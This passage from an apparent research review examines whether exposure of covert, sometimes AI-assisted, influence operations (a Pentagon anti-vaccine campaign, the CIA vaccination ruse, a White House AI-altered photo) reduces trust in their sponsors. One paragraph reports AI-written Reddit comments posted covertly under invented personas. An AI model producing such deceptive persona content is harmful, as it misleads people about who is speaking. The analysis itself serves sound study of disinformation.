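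Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, found no such loss, on average, in readers' behavior. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news. The article came with either the agency photograph or a close AI copy, and half the pictures carried a line naming their source. Readers could then request the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards they said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

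| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The differences in the last column are no larger than chance would produce. The label did little because few readers took it in, and almost half of them said a genuine photograph was AI-generated.

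Readers' beliefs about the picture were associated with a much larger difference. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they rated The Conversation lower for accuracy and trustworthiness, even when the picture was real. One reader who did notice the label wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated".

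Adena and colleagues conclude that believing the picture was AI-generated causes the penalty, but they could not assign beliefs at random, and readers who already disliked the site may have been more likely to think its picture was fake. They therefore compared readers whom the label had led to think the picture was AI-generated with otherwise similar readers. This comparison also showed lower ratings of the site, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be useful.

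Among these studies, the unlabelled AI image comes closest to a trusted institution misleading its readers with AI. It did not lower ratings of the site on average, but the researchers disclosed that the image was AI-generated only at the end and did not ask for the ratings again. Readers who later learned that a newspaper had passed off an AI picture as a photograph might well react more strongly than those who had seen a label from the start.

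The experiments don't separate the effect of deception on trust from the effect of using AI. To do that, researchers would have to show people the same lie from the same sponsor, once as the work of AI and once as the work of a person, along with honest messages of both kinds. None of the studies above did all of this, so some of the mistrust that people express towards sponsors of AI deception may be mistrust of AI. That would also reduce trust in an honest public body that uses a chatbot.

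### Foreign governments in borrowed and labelled clothes

States disguised their messages long before generative AI. The Chinese government has bought space in the Washington Post and the Telegraph for advertisements laid out like news stories. *Camouflaged propaganda* (Dai and Luqiu, 2020) tested some of these in an online survey experiment. Participants struggled to tell them from ordinary articles, regardless of education or media literacy. The advertisements were more convincing when people took them for news from an independent paper than when they appeared in a government-controlled outlet.

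When people did detect an advertisement, they lost trust in the newspaper that had carried it, which is understandable because the paper had taken money to let a sponsor mislead them. This also suits Beijing, which pays to use the newspaper's credibility. If readers see through the disguise, the newspaper bears at least part of the loss of trust.

Twitter used to put a small grey "state-affiliated media" tag on the accounts of some government outlets. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* describes a test of these tags on 2,555 Americans in May 2022. Participants saw tweets from state media outlets with no tag or with a tag that named China, Serbia or no country. Another group saw a label on the false tweets saying that fact-checkers had found them false.

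The tags had no measurable effect on trust in the outlet (−0.028 points on a four-point scale). It did not matter whether the country was China, which Americans tend to dislike, or Serbia, about which they are neutral. However, only 15% to 31% of the people shown a tag could correctly recall it. If a quarter of them noticed it and only they reacted, their trust could have fallen by more than a third of a point within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of small grey tags than about how people react to learning that a state is behind a message.

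The fact-check label is more informative. About half the people who saw it remembered it, and it lowered the false tweets' average accuracy rating from 1.92 to 1.73. Trust in the outlet that posted them did not measurably fall (−0.026), much as Jungherr's partisans condemned the trick without changing their view of the party. Some participants may have trusted the outlet so little to begin with that a false tweet did not surprise them. Others seem to have misunderstood the idea of state-affiliated media, since a third of participants said at the start that they had at least a moderate amount of trust in it.

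### When people blame a foreign power

Two experiments have found that people do hold someone responsible. Both involved a foreign state that many participants already saw as a threat.

In Germany, Palchikova and Schulte-Cloos, in *The Impact of Anti-Democratic Foreign Influence on Affective Polarization*, showed people a graphic of the links between Russian disinformation channels on the messaging service Telegram and one of two populist parties, the far-right AfD or the newer BSW. Positive feelings towards both parties fell, mainly among people who did not identify with a party. In a second test, participants chose between pairs of candidates whose characteristics the researchers varied, and people without a party again penalised candidates from both parties. Participants who saw the AfD graphic also turned against pro-Russian candidates and preferred those who were tough on Russia.

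Unattached Germans thus did what American independents had not. The German case involved an accusation of helping a hostile government rather than faking an advertisement, and a picture of a network may be harder to dismiss than a few sentences. The parties also differed. Palchikova and Schulte-Cloos argue that BSW supporters had no strong identity to protect because the party was so new, and they found no defensive backlash among them. That fits the idea that an old reputation protects a sponsor better than a young one, although two parties are weak evidence for a general rule.

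The Germans were judging parties that had spread material sponsored by Russia. Russia was harmed indirectly, because politicians sympathetic to it lost support. A state that spreads its material through a friendly party may therefore damage that party.

In Taiwan, people blamed the suspected sponsor without any evidence against it. In *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, Bauer and Wilson (2022) showed people a rumour that had actually circulated, which defamed the governing, independence-leaning Democratic Progressive Party. Some also read a rebuttal. Neither text mentioned China, but both worsened attitudes towards the mainland, and the rebuttal strongly increased support for Taiwanese independence. This happened across the political spectrum, including among people closer to the opposition Kuomintang, which favours better relations with Beijing.

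Bauer and Wilson describe a false story that Taiwanese tourists stranded by a typhoon in Osaka had to declare themselves Chinese to get a bus out of the airport. Taiwan's representative in Osaka took his own life after wide public criticism. Investigative reporters traced early posts to addresses in Beijing, but prosecutors also charged an influencer who supported the Democratic Progressive Party with inciting the criticism. If Beijing was behind the rumour, it strengthened the cause it most opposes. But a government with China's reputation in Taiwan may also be blamed for rumours that other people started, which gives it less reason to refrain from spreading its own.

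According to Bauer and Wilson, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that Americans disapproved less of foreign interference with fake news when it was meant to help the candidate they preferred. In Taiwan, the threat to self-government can outweigh party loyalty, but few countries face such a threat. A foreign sponsor that picks a side in a polarised country can expect less disapproval from some of that side's supporters.

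### A government that misled its own public

In all the experiments on states so far, the audience was foreign. *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes* (Xiang and Neo, 2024) tested a domestic audience, surveying 2,186 people in China in June 2021 about the economy or air pollution. A control group read neutral information. A second group also read a flattering official statistic, and a third read the statistic followed by a correction from reputable sources. For air pollution, the official figure for fine particles in Beijing in 2014 was 85.9 micrograms per cubic metre, while a team at Peking University had found an average of 98.6.

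| Support for the government, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with the control group | Economy | Air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| After the official statistic | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| After the statistic and the correction | +4.1 | +7.0 |

People who read the correction were less inclined to believe official figures, by 4.3 points for the economy and 4.0 for air pollution. Their support for the government fell by about 2.6 points in each case, just short of statistical significance, and stayed above the level in the control group. Taken at face value, these results mean the government kept part of the benefit B even after people had read that the statistic was misleading, because R was too small to cancel it.

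There are several reasons to doubt that interpretation. Xiang and Neo did not ask the control group whether official figures were truthful, so it is unclear whether the correction left people more doubtful of those figures than if they had never seen the statistic. The correction on the economy drew partly on central inspectors who had denounced falsified data in the north-east, so readers could blame local officials and perhaps credit Beijing with catching them. Some respondents may also have thought it unwise to criticise the government in a survey. Among people outside the Communist Party, support was reliably higher than in the control group after the air pollution correction but not after the economic one.

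Lying about a statistic may also damage trust less than denying something that turns out to be true. *When "Fake News" Becomes Real* (Wang and Huang, 2021) studies false denials by the Chinese government, and Xiang and Neo cite research of this kind as evidence that such denials can backfire on the state. Big Think gives the example of a doctor named Li, whom Chinese officials reprimanded for "spreading rumors" about what proved to be COVID-19. He died of the disease, and the government later declared him a martyr. A citizen who believed the denial learns that the government was wrong and that it called an honest man a liar. Sponsors of influence operations usually deny involvement when investigators name them, so a denial that is later disproved could damage trust in them more than the operation did.

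### The experiment that nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have shown people that a government, their own or a foreign one, ran a covert campaign with AI and then measured whether they trusted that government less. That would be the most direct test of whether these operations erode trust in the institutions that run them. The experiments on the American parties, the Chinese statistics and the Taiwanese rumour each cover part of it, but the parties are not state agencies, and the other two experiments did not involve AI.

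*AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* (Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, 2025), an Australian study, concerns institutions that investigate false information made with AI, rather than institutions that spread it. The registered plan was to survey about 3,500 adults in December 2025. Each would read about an election in an imaginary country, after which an electoral commission, independent fact-checkers or a social media platform investigated false information made with AI. The investigators would report finding a lot of it, a moderate amount or very little, and that almost no voters, some voters or most voters could recognise it. The outcomes include satisfaction with democracy, trust in the election result and trust in the investigators' findings. The registry entry lists no results.

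The study's results, when they appear, will not show what happens to a sponsor, because the description does not identify who made the false information. They could show whose accusation people believe, which matters for attribution. With 27 versions of the text and about 130 readers for each, the study can detect differences between single versions only if they are at least about a third of a standard deviation. Comparing the three kinds of investigator pools nine versions for each and should detect differences of about 0.12 standard deviations.

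Experiments on covert government activity are possible in principle, and the handbook chapter *Experiments on Political Activity Governments Want to Keep Hidden* (2021) argues that they let social scientists draw more reliable conclusions about it. A direct test of AI operations could start from a real one that investigators have already traced to a state. One group would see a fake from the operation, a second would also learn that it was fake, and a third would also learn who made it. A fourth would get the same account as the third, without any mention of AI. The researchers would then ask everyone how much they believed an unrelated statement by that government, such as a health warning, and ask again some weeks later. The difference between the second and third groups would estimate R, and the difference between the third and fourth would show how much of R was due to AI.

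A study like this could use the fake recording of the Ukrainian consul to ask Ecuadorians about Russia. Asking Russians would be much harder. Researchers need true cases, because inventing an operation would mean lying about a government. A sponsor that controls the press at home can keep most of its citizens from hearing about those cases. Asking those citizens whether they trust the state less would put the researchers at risk, and some respondents would have good reason not to answer truthfully.

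## What followed when real state operations came to light

The exposure of a real state operation can substitute for the missing experiment if someone was already collecting data when the news broke, but that rarely happens. The best-measured case dates from 2011 and did not involve AI. There have been many predictions about how the recent AI cases affect trust, but hardly any measurements.

### The CIA's vaccination drive in Pakistan

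In 2010 the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Before any raid, the agency wanted to compare DNA from the children inside with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive as cover. He hired junior health workers who did not know its real purpose. In March 2011 they began vaccinating children in a poor part of the city, then moved to the suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they got the DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July the Guardian revealed the ruse.

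The CIA did this to gather intelligence, not to change anyone's opinions. But parents had let the vaccinators in because they trusted health workers, and the public learned that a foreign state had secretly exploited that trust.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured how vaccination changed afterwards. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another.

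The researchers first compared children by date of birth. Pakistani parents mostly decide about the first polio dose within three months of a birth, so parents of children born after July 2011 decided after the news, and most parents of children born before March 2011 had already decided. They left out the children born in between. For the measles vaccine, which children receive from nine months, they moved the earlier cut-off back to July 2010.

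They then compared districts by their support for Islamist parties. The Pakistani Taliban used the news to attack vaccines, and their message should have reached and convinced more parents where these parties were popular. They measured support by each district's vote share for a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election. The coalition won only 3% nationally but more than 20% in some districts.

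Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccination fell from 45% to 35% in a district that liked these parties and from 45% to 44% in one that did not. The first district's extra nine-point drop would be the estimated effect of the ruse and the propaganda that followed it. Lasting differences between districts, such as poverty, do not affect this estimate, nor does anything that affected the whole country equally. The method assumes that, without the news, vaccination would have changed by the same amount in both districts. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked this on children born before the news and found no sign that the districts were already diverging.

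The data came from a household survey covering 18,795 children under two in 115 districts. For every standard deviation of extra support for the Islamist parties, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. The shares vaccinated against measles and with the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. According to the published estimate, vaccination in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. That is 10 or 11 children in every hundred.

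The fall in vaccination across Pakistan must have been smaller than this figure, because vaccination looked much the same before and after the news in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support. The averages are low because the researchers counted a dose only if the interviewer saw it recorded on the child's vaccination card, but only 3.6% of parents said they had not vaccinated a child against polio. Cards are more reliable than memory, though a suspicious parent might hide one. The share of families with a card did not change more in Islamist districts than elsewhere, so hidden cards are unlikely to explain the fall.

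Fewer vaccinations seem to have led to more disease. Each standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district a year, an increase nearly equal to the average district's count. Since only about one infected child in 200 shows symptoms, each case implies many more infections.

Families in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to consult a qualified medical worker when their children fell ill, and mothers there became more likely to give birth with a traditional attendant.

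### What the Taliban added

Islamist preachers had been telling Pakistanis for years that polio drops were a plot to sterilise Muslims. The CIA's use of a vaccination team as a front gave them evidence for a related claim, that vaccinators were spies. The Taliban used it, and named Afridi in a religious ruling in June 2012. Few parents could check what was in a vaccine, so they had to judge the people who brought it. A parent who had just learned that one vaccination team was a front had reason to suspect others, much as the Bayesian listener raises her estimate of q.

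Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tried to separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda. Vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders and word of mouth, and where more of those who relied on religious leaders also supported the Taliban. If the news alone had put parents off, the fall should have been largest where people followed Pakistan's mainstream media, which covered the ruse widely and generally supported vaccines. The fall was about three points larger for girls than for boys, as expected if parents believed the rumour about sterilisation, which concerned girls in particular.

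The evidence about media habits comes from a 2013 survey, taken after the ruse was exposed, so the researchers call it suggestive. They have no district where the Taliban campaigned without the CIA having acted, or where the CIA acted without a Taliban campaign. The ruse and the campaign probably had their effect only in combination.

The researchers also considered whether vaccinators had simply stopped coming. Official records show that drives were as frequent in Islamist districts as elsewhere, and the children in the main sample were born before July 2012, when the Taliban began a campaign of violence against vaccination workers that killed seventy people.

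The harm to the CIA itself is harder to establish, because the study measures what parents did, not how much Pakistanis trusted the CIA or the United States. The exposure certainly harmed vaccinators who had nothing to do with Abbottabad and children whose parents turned vaccinators away. Afridi received a 33-year prison sentence. After the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested, the White House announced that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes as cover again.

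Some of the lost trust came back. The gap between districts narrowed among children born after mid-2012. By then vaccinators were carrying religious rulings in favour of vaccines, and videos on their phones, to show doubtful parents. This may explain the change, though the study did not test it.

### The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines

Nine years after Abbottabad, the American military ran a secret campaign against vaccines. Reuters revealed it on 14 June 2024 in an investigation that Interaksyon published in the Philippines as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024).

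From the spring of 2020, soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, ran fake accounts that posed as ordinary Filipinos. Reuters found at least 300 of them on X. They posted in Tagalog under a slogan that means "China is the virus" and told readers that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines were fake. China's Sinovac vaccine, available from March 2021, was the first that Filipinos could get. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts run from Tampa told Muslims that the Chinese vaccines contained pork. X judged the Philippine accounts to be a coordinated bot campaign. But the operation predates the spread of generative AI, and nothing in the reporting suggests AI wrote the posts.

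Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan, and China was offering its vaccine to countries that the United States was slow to supply. At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign. The military could overrule them because Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, had signed a secret order in 2019 that let commanders run such operations without diplomats' approval. An officer involved told Reuters that "we weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

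Several groups knew about the accounts long before the Filipino public did. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had easily spotted them. The Biden White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, though some posts continued. In 2022 Stanford researchers identified some of the accounts as pro-Western bots, and the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was reviewing its operations. Neither report revealed the campaign against vaccines. The Pentagon's audit faulted its main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing covert influence services.

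The Pentagon publicly defended its work. In Task & Purpose's *Pentagon defends anti-vaccine disinformation program in the Philippines*, spokeswoman Lisa Lawrence said that the department counters "malign influence" and that China had started a disinformation campaign about the virus. She did not address the program's effect on public health.

The Pentagon was more contrite in its private reply to Manila. Philippine Daily Inquirer's *PH reaches out to shed light on US’ alleged anti-vax campaign* reports that, according to a foreign ministry official's testimony at a Senate hearing, Philippine diplomats asked the American embassy about the report and were referred to the Defense Department. In a document dated 25 June, the Pentagon admitted "some missteps" and, as The Express Tribune reported, called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities". Neither government published the document. Filipinos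 heard of it because Harry Roque, a former presidential spokesman, described it on a podcast, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024).

### What Filipinos told pollsters

Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* makes a claim about U.S. credibility that can be roughly checked, because the polling firm Social Weather Stations (SWS) regularly asks Filipinos how much they trust particular countries. Its net trust rating is the percentage with much trust minus the percentage with little.

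| SWS survey | Net trust in the United States | Stage of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | +67 | Before it began |
| July 2020 (by mobile phone) | +42 | Running, unknown to the public |
| December 2024 | +61 | Six months after discovery |
| April 2025 | +58 | Ten months after |
| June 2025 | +63 | A year after |
| June 2026 | +42 | Two years after |

The figures come from The Philippine Star (2020), Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Our trust in other countries*, Manila Bulletin's *United States gets 'very good' trust rating* (2025) and GMA News' *SWS*. The drop in 2020 can't be a reaction to the campaign, because the public didn't know about it yet, and Filipinos' trust in Australia and China fell in the same months. The three surveys in the year after discovery show no damage. With samples of about 1,200, two surveys can differ by roughly five points by chance, so chance alone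 could explain the whole range from +58 to +63.

These surveys lack an SWS reading from just before June 2024. The nearest substitute is a February 2024 poll by another firm, Oculum. *Poll* (Mateo, 2024) reported that 75% of Filipinos in that survey had "great trust" in the United States. In June 2025, 72% told SWS they had much trust in the country. Because the two firms worded their questions differently, the comparison rules out a collapse in trust but not a small loss.

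The fall to +42 by June 2026 is large, but it came long after the revelation and had other likely causes. By then the United States had gone to war with Iran, and its reputation was slipping in many countries. Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026) reports that a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people, which overlapped with the war, found China viewed more favourably than the United States in much of the world. The United States still led in six countries, including the Philippines.

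A country's rating is a rough measure of what people think of its armed forces. The SWS question names only the country, and in a *Philippine Daily Inquirer* column, a writer who helps run the surveys guesses that most respondents think first of how Filipino workers fare there. Still, a scandal can change a rating. Singapore's turned negative in 1995 after the country executed Flor Contemplacion, a Filipina maid, and later recovered.

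The Pentagon's campaign apparently stirred no comparable anger. Perhaps few people heard of it, and many who did may have disliked China enough to forgive it. Filipinos' net trust in China was −54, the lowest SWS has recorded, in the month Reuters published its report. Those Filipinos would then resemble the American voters who condemned their party's AI deception but liked the party as much as before. In December 2025, 82% of Filipinos trusted the United States to help protect their country's interests, according to a Pulse Asia poll reported by the Daily Tribune (2026).

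No comparable series shows what happened to trust in vaccines. In June 2021 President Duterte threatened to jail people who refused a shot, when only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated. But a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary, and rich countries had bought up much of the world's supply. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the Pentagon's posts or whether any of them went without a vaccine as a result. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, said she was sure that many people had died of COVID-19 unnecessarily. She may well be right, but nobody can say how many of those deaths the posts caused.

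### A photograph from the White House

The third case very probably did involve AI, and the sponsor posted the fake under its own name. On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota, where a local official of the immigration agency ICE is a pastor. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. About half an hour later the White House posted the same scene with tears on her face and a caption calling her a "far-left agitator". A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that her skin also seemed darker. The White House picture looked real and carried no notice that it had been altered, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

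Journalists identified the fake within hours, chiefly because Noem had already published the original. In *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), The Intercept used image search engines to establish that the weeping version had first appeared on the White House account. It also ran the picture through SynthID, which detects hidden marks left by Google's AI tools. The first test showed that someone had used those tools. Later tests, run at Google's request, gave conflicting results, and one classified the altered picture as authentic. Google could not explain the discrepancy. Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day.

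The White House did not deny altering the picture. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, wrote that "the memes will continue", and a colleague mocked the critics. David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, suggested that calling the picture a meme was meant to pass it off as a joke and deflect criticism (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*). Zach Henry, a Republican consultant quoted in the same article, said that people who spend much of their time online would recognise a meme, while their grandparents would see something that looked real and ask about it.

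Experts quickly predicted a loss of trust. They may be right, but the two cited here offered no data. Michael Spikes, who studies media literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that such pictures erode the trust people should have in the government to give them accurate information, though he added that he is wary of the word "trust". Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA expected officials elsewhere to take the White House's example as permission to do the same.

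A related poll doesn't answer the question. In October 2025, 70% of Americans disapproved of an AI video Donald Trump had posted, in which he drops brown sludge on protesters from a fighter jet, and 20% approved, according to The Hill's *Most Americans share negative view of Trump AI posts*. The video was obviously fake, and the poll measured approval, not trust. Many of those who disapproved probably distrusted Trump already.

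The other poll appeared in May 2026, after a gunman allegedly tried to storm a dinner that Trump was attending. Michigan Public's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure* (2026) reported that 30% of Americans thought at least one of the attempts on his life had been staged. His staff's circulation of doctored photographs might explain some of that suspicion. But conspiracy theories about shootings are much older than AI, and the poll did not ask people about the photograph or why they were suspicious.

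Even with a poll taken the week after the arrest, researchers would have had difficulty isolating the picture's effect, because immigration officers had recently killed two people in Minneapolis and people on all political sides were spreading altered images of the events.

The picture was most likely to harm the Justice Department, which had to prosecute Levy Armstrong. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, thought it would not lead a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any real penalty.

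### War videos and a Reddit forum

Both sides used synthetic media openly in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Interaksyon's *Slopaganda wars*, by the philosophers Mark Alfano and Michał Klincewicz, describes AI-made scenes of attacks on Tel Aviv and American bases, which Iran and its sympathisers passed off as real. It also describes videos, reportedly by an Iranian team, that show Trump and Satan as Lego figures. The White House mixed footage of real strikes with clips from films and video games. Alfano and Klincewicz argue that videos like the Lego ones work by associating a person with a feeling, even though nobody mistakes them for news. They expect the quantity of such material to make people doubt genuine footage too, which would harm trustworthy institutions.

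They measured none of this, and the available polls can't settle whether the videos reduced trust in the governments behind them. Axios reported that America's standing fell during the war, but many people opposed the war for reasons unrelated to the videos. Filipinos gave Iran a net trust rating of −23 in June 2025, before the videos came out, and the same rating in June 2026, after they had. Living so far from the fighting, Filipinos may have ignored the videos, or they may already have thought too little of Iran for a fake missile strike to matter.

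A smaller case more closely resembled a covert AI operation. In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions, announced that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Some comments were written in the voices of invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The researchers had told the moderators after the experiment ended. Users protested, and the researchers gave up their plan to publish. Measuring any loss of trust in universities, or among members, would require a survey from before the experiment.

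### Who paid, and how late

The covert operations stayed hidden long enough to help the people who ordered them. Pakistanis learned of the vaccination drive four months after it started, and Filipinos learned of the Pentagon's accounts after four years. By then Esper had long since left the Pentagon, and the administration that had to answer for the campaign was the one that had stopped it. The inequality for a sponsor's choice treats the sponsor as a single actor who will still be there when the reputational loss arrives. In the invented example, the expected loss was 4 and the benefit was 10. An official who expects three quarters of discoveries to come after he leaves might count a loss of only 1.

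Early discovery did not restrain the White House. Its fake was identified the same day, and it turned its reply into a slogan. Admitting a fake can do little damage when supporters enjoy the joke and opponents expected nothing better. Officials had little need to deny the other operations either. The Defense Secretary confirmed Afridi's role in January 2012, six months after the Guardian's report, and the Pentagon admitted its campaign while changing the subject to China.

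In Pakistan and the Philippines, the consequences fell on health workers who still needed the public's trust. Vaccinators in Pakistan needed parents to let them in. Filipino doctors had to recommend Sinovac, when it was the main vaccine they had, to people who were seeing posts that called it fake. The doctors did not know that an ally had written some of those posts.

The loss in Pakistan was large enough to show up in a household survey partly because the Taliban had a reason to keep repeating the story to parents. Nobody appears to have done the same in the Philippines. China had a motive, but Filipinos trusted few countries less, and its foreign ministry told Reuters by email that it had long accused Washington of spreading misinformation. The damage from exposure may therefore depend less on what the sponsor did than on whether somebody the audience believes wants to keep talking about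 it.

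## Sponsors that gain from covert influence or general distrust

The American officials who ordered the exposed operations suffered few consequences, and some sponsors may benefit overall, either because a covert message makes people like them or because general doubt protects them. Researchers have measured these gains more often than the reputational loss R in the sponsor's inequality, partly because they can show people real propaganda without accusing anyone.

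### Influencers who made Americans like China more

On TikTok, Chinese state outlets such as CGTN compete with private creators, Chinese and foreign, who film the country's trains, food and skylines. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) searched for videos tagged "#China" and identified 204 influencers who regularly praised the country, as well as 24 state media accounts. About 10% of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5% of the state outlets'.

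They then built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. They randomly gave each person a feed with real videos by the influencers, one with real videos from state media, or one with nothing about China. Most people could skip videos, as on the real app, but a fifth had to watch everything.

Afterwards, participants rated China on a four-point scale. Among people who could skip videos, the influencers raised the average rating by 0.21 points and state media lowered it by 0.09. The changes were similar among people who had to watch everything (+0.17 and −0.09), although in this smaller group the fall after state media could be due to chance. Incerti and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of video would improve opinions of China. People watched an average of 27% of each state video and 28% of each influencer video, so the state videos' failure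 was not due to a lack of viewing.

Incerti and colleagues used real videos for the sake of realism, so they could not tell whether the messenger or the message made the difference. The influencers' most effective videos explained why China supposedly has no homelessness or showed off electric cars and high-speed trains. State media did worst with clips of the foreign ministry criticising American tariffs and of Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. The most damaging clip showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road, but the estimates for single videos are unreliable because each viewer saw several.

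The researchers told all participants before the experiment that they might see content from the Chinese government. This notice probably made them warier than ordinary TikTok users, but the influencers still persuaded them. It may also have made them quicker to recognise and resent the state's own videos. However, a general notice is much weaker than attribution because it does not identify which videos to suspect.

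China's reputation improved most through people with no visible tie to the state, which is attractive to a sponsor. If no tie exists, investigators have nothing to discover. Incerti and colleagues estimate that the typical influencer earns $400 to $800 a month from views alone, but they could not observe whether any government also paid these influencers. Some of them may just like China, in which case Beijing benefits without running an influence operation.

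The researchers measured the gain minutes after the videos and do not know how long it lasted. The videos did not make people less likely to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen. People can like a country without believing its government, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they would now trust a statement from Beijing.

The influencers were real people. An operator could now invent a traveller and generate videos of him admiring Shenzhen. Most viewers in Amacher and colleagues' study mistook synthetic speakers for real ones, so such videos might work nearly as well, but the influencer experiment did not test this.

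### Two weeks with a Beijing-backed newspaper

A field experiment in Taiwan lasted longer and came closer to real politics. In 2008 Tsai Eng-meng, a Taiwanese billionaire with large business interests on the mainland, bought the China Times group, which owns a newspaper and two television networks. Media scholars and former employees say the group takes editorial instructions from Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office. *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) tested the effect of the group's news on voters before the January 2020 presidential election, in which Beijing preferred Han Kuo-yu, the Kuomintang candidate.

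Kao randomly assigned participants to get access to a website with the group's political news, a similar site with its entertainment news, or no website. For two weeks, people with a website received daily reminders, and those who averaged three minutes a day on it earned about five dollars. Between the two surveys, support for Han rose by 7.7 percentage points among people without a website, 8.7 among those offered entertainment news and 20.3 among those offered political news. Attitudes towards China also improved by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

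Only 949 of the 2,077 people who took the first survey completed the second, and those who had read more were more likely to stay. When Kao assumed that the news had no effect on those who dropped out, the estimated effects shrank but did not disappear. The circumstances also favoured persuasion, since Han was an unconventional candidate and about 40% of the participants were undecided a month before the vote. He lost by 38.6% to 57.1%. Kao estimates that the group's website added about 1.7 percentage points to his vote share, but the calculation uses web traffic figures from five years later.

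China's role was only partly hidden, since every article carried the China Times name and the group's links to Beijing were already a public controversy. The gains still came from voters without a party and those friendly to China. Among voters sceptical of China, the news had no measurable effect on the vote and worsened opinions of both Han and China. After reading the same articles, China-friendly participants were much less likely than the sceptics to call the outlet "red media", the Taiwanese term for media under Beijing's influence. If readers can decide for themselves whether a report of foreign control is true, a sponsor may keep its influence after being named, at least among people who like its message.

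Bauer and Wilson's experiment, also in Taiwan, found the opposite. Their rumour worsened attitudes towards the mainland even among people close to the Kuomintang. This may be because the rumour was a defamatory story of the kind Taiwanese people associate with Chinese interference, whereas Kao's participants read slanted but otherwise ordinary election news over two weeks.

A state can sometimes gain from influencing people openly. In 2020 researchers showed 4,677 people in India one of three sets of five real tweets. In one set Chinese diplomats advertised aid and friendship, such as donations to the Indian Red Cross, in another they attacked the United States, and the third was about entertainment. The friendly tweets improved opinions of the Chinese government by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They improved opinions even in the half of the survey run just after a border clash in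 which Chinese troops killed at least 20 Indian soldiers. The attacks on the United States achieved nothing before the clash, and after it they worsened opinions of the Chinese people and improved opinions of Americans.

In both India and the TikTok experiment, messages that praised China or offered help worked, while attacks on the United States had no effect or backfired. Much of the influencers' advantage over state media may therefore come from their cheerful subjects. If so, a government that wants foreigners to like it could gain something by posting about subjects such as its railways under its own name, without the risk of being caught running a covert campaign.

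### The liar's dividend

A sponsor with something to hide needs people to doubt evidence more than it needs them to believe its own claims. Suppose a true recording shows a minister taking a bribe, and a listener had thought he was 10% likely to be guilty. If she thinks such a recording is only 2% as likely to appear if he is innocent as if he is guilty, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 85%. If fakes have become so common that she raises the 2% figure to 20%, her estimate reaches only 36%. The minister benefits from other people's forgeries just by reminding her that they exist.

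The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested it on 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most participants read about the scandal, but in two of the experiments half watched it on video. The researchers chose politicians who no longer held or sought office, to avoid affecting a real vote.

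In four of the experiments, some participants then read nothing further, while others read an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story. In one version he said that nobody can know what is true because there is so much misinformation. In the other he accused his opponents of saying anything to hurt him and appealed to his supporters. The table shows how many standard deviations each response raised support for him compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

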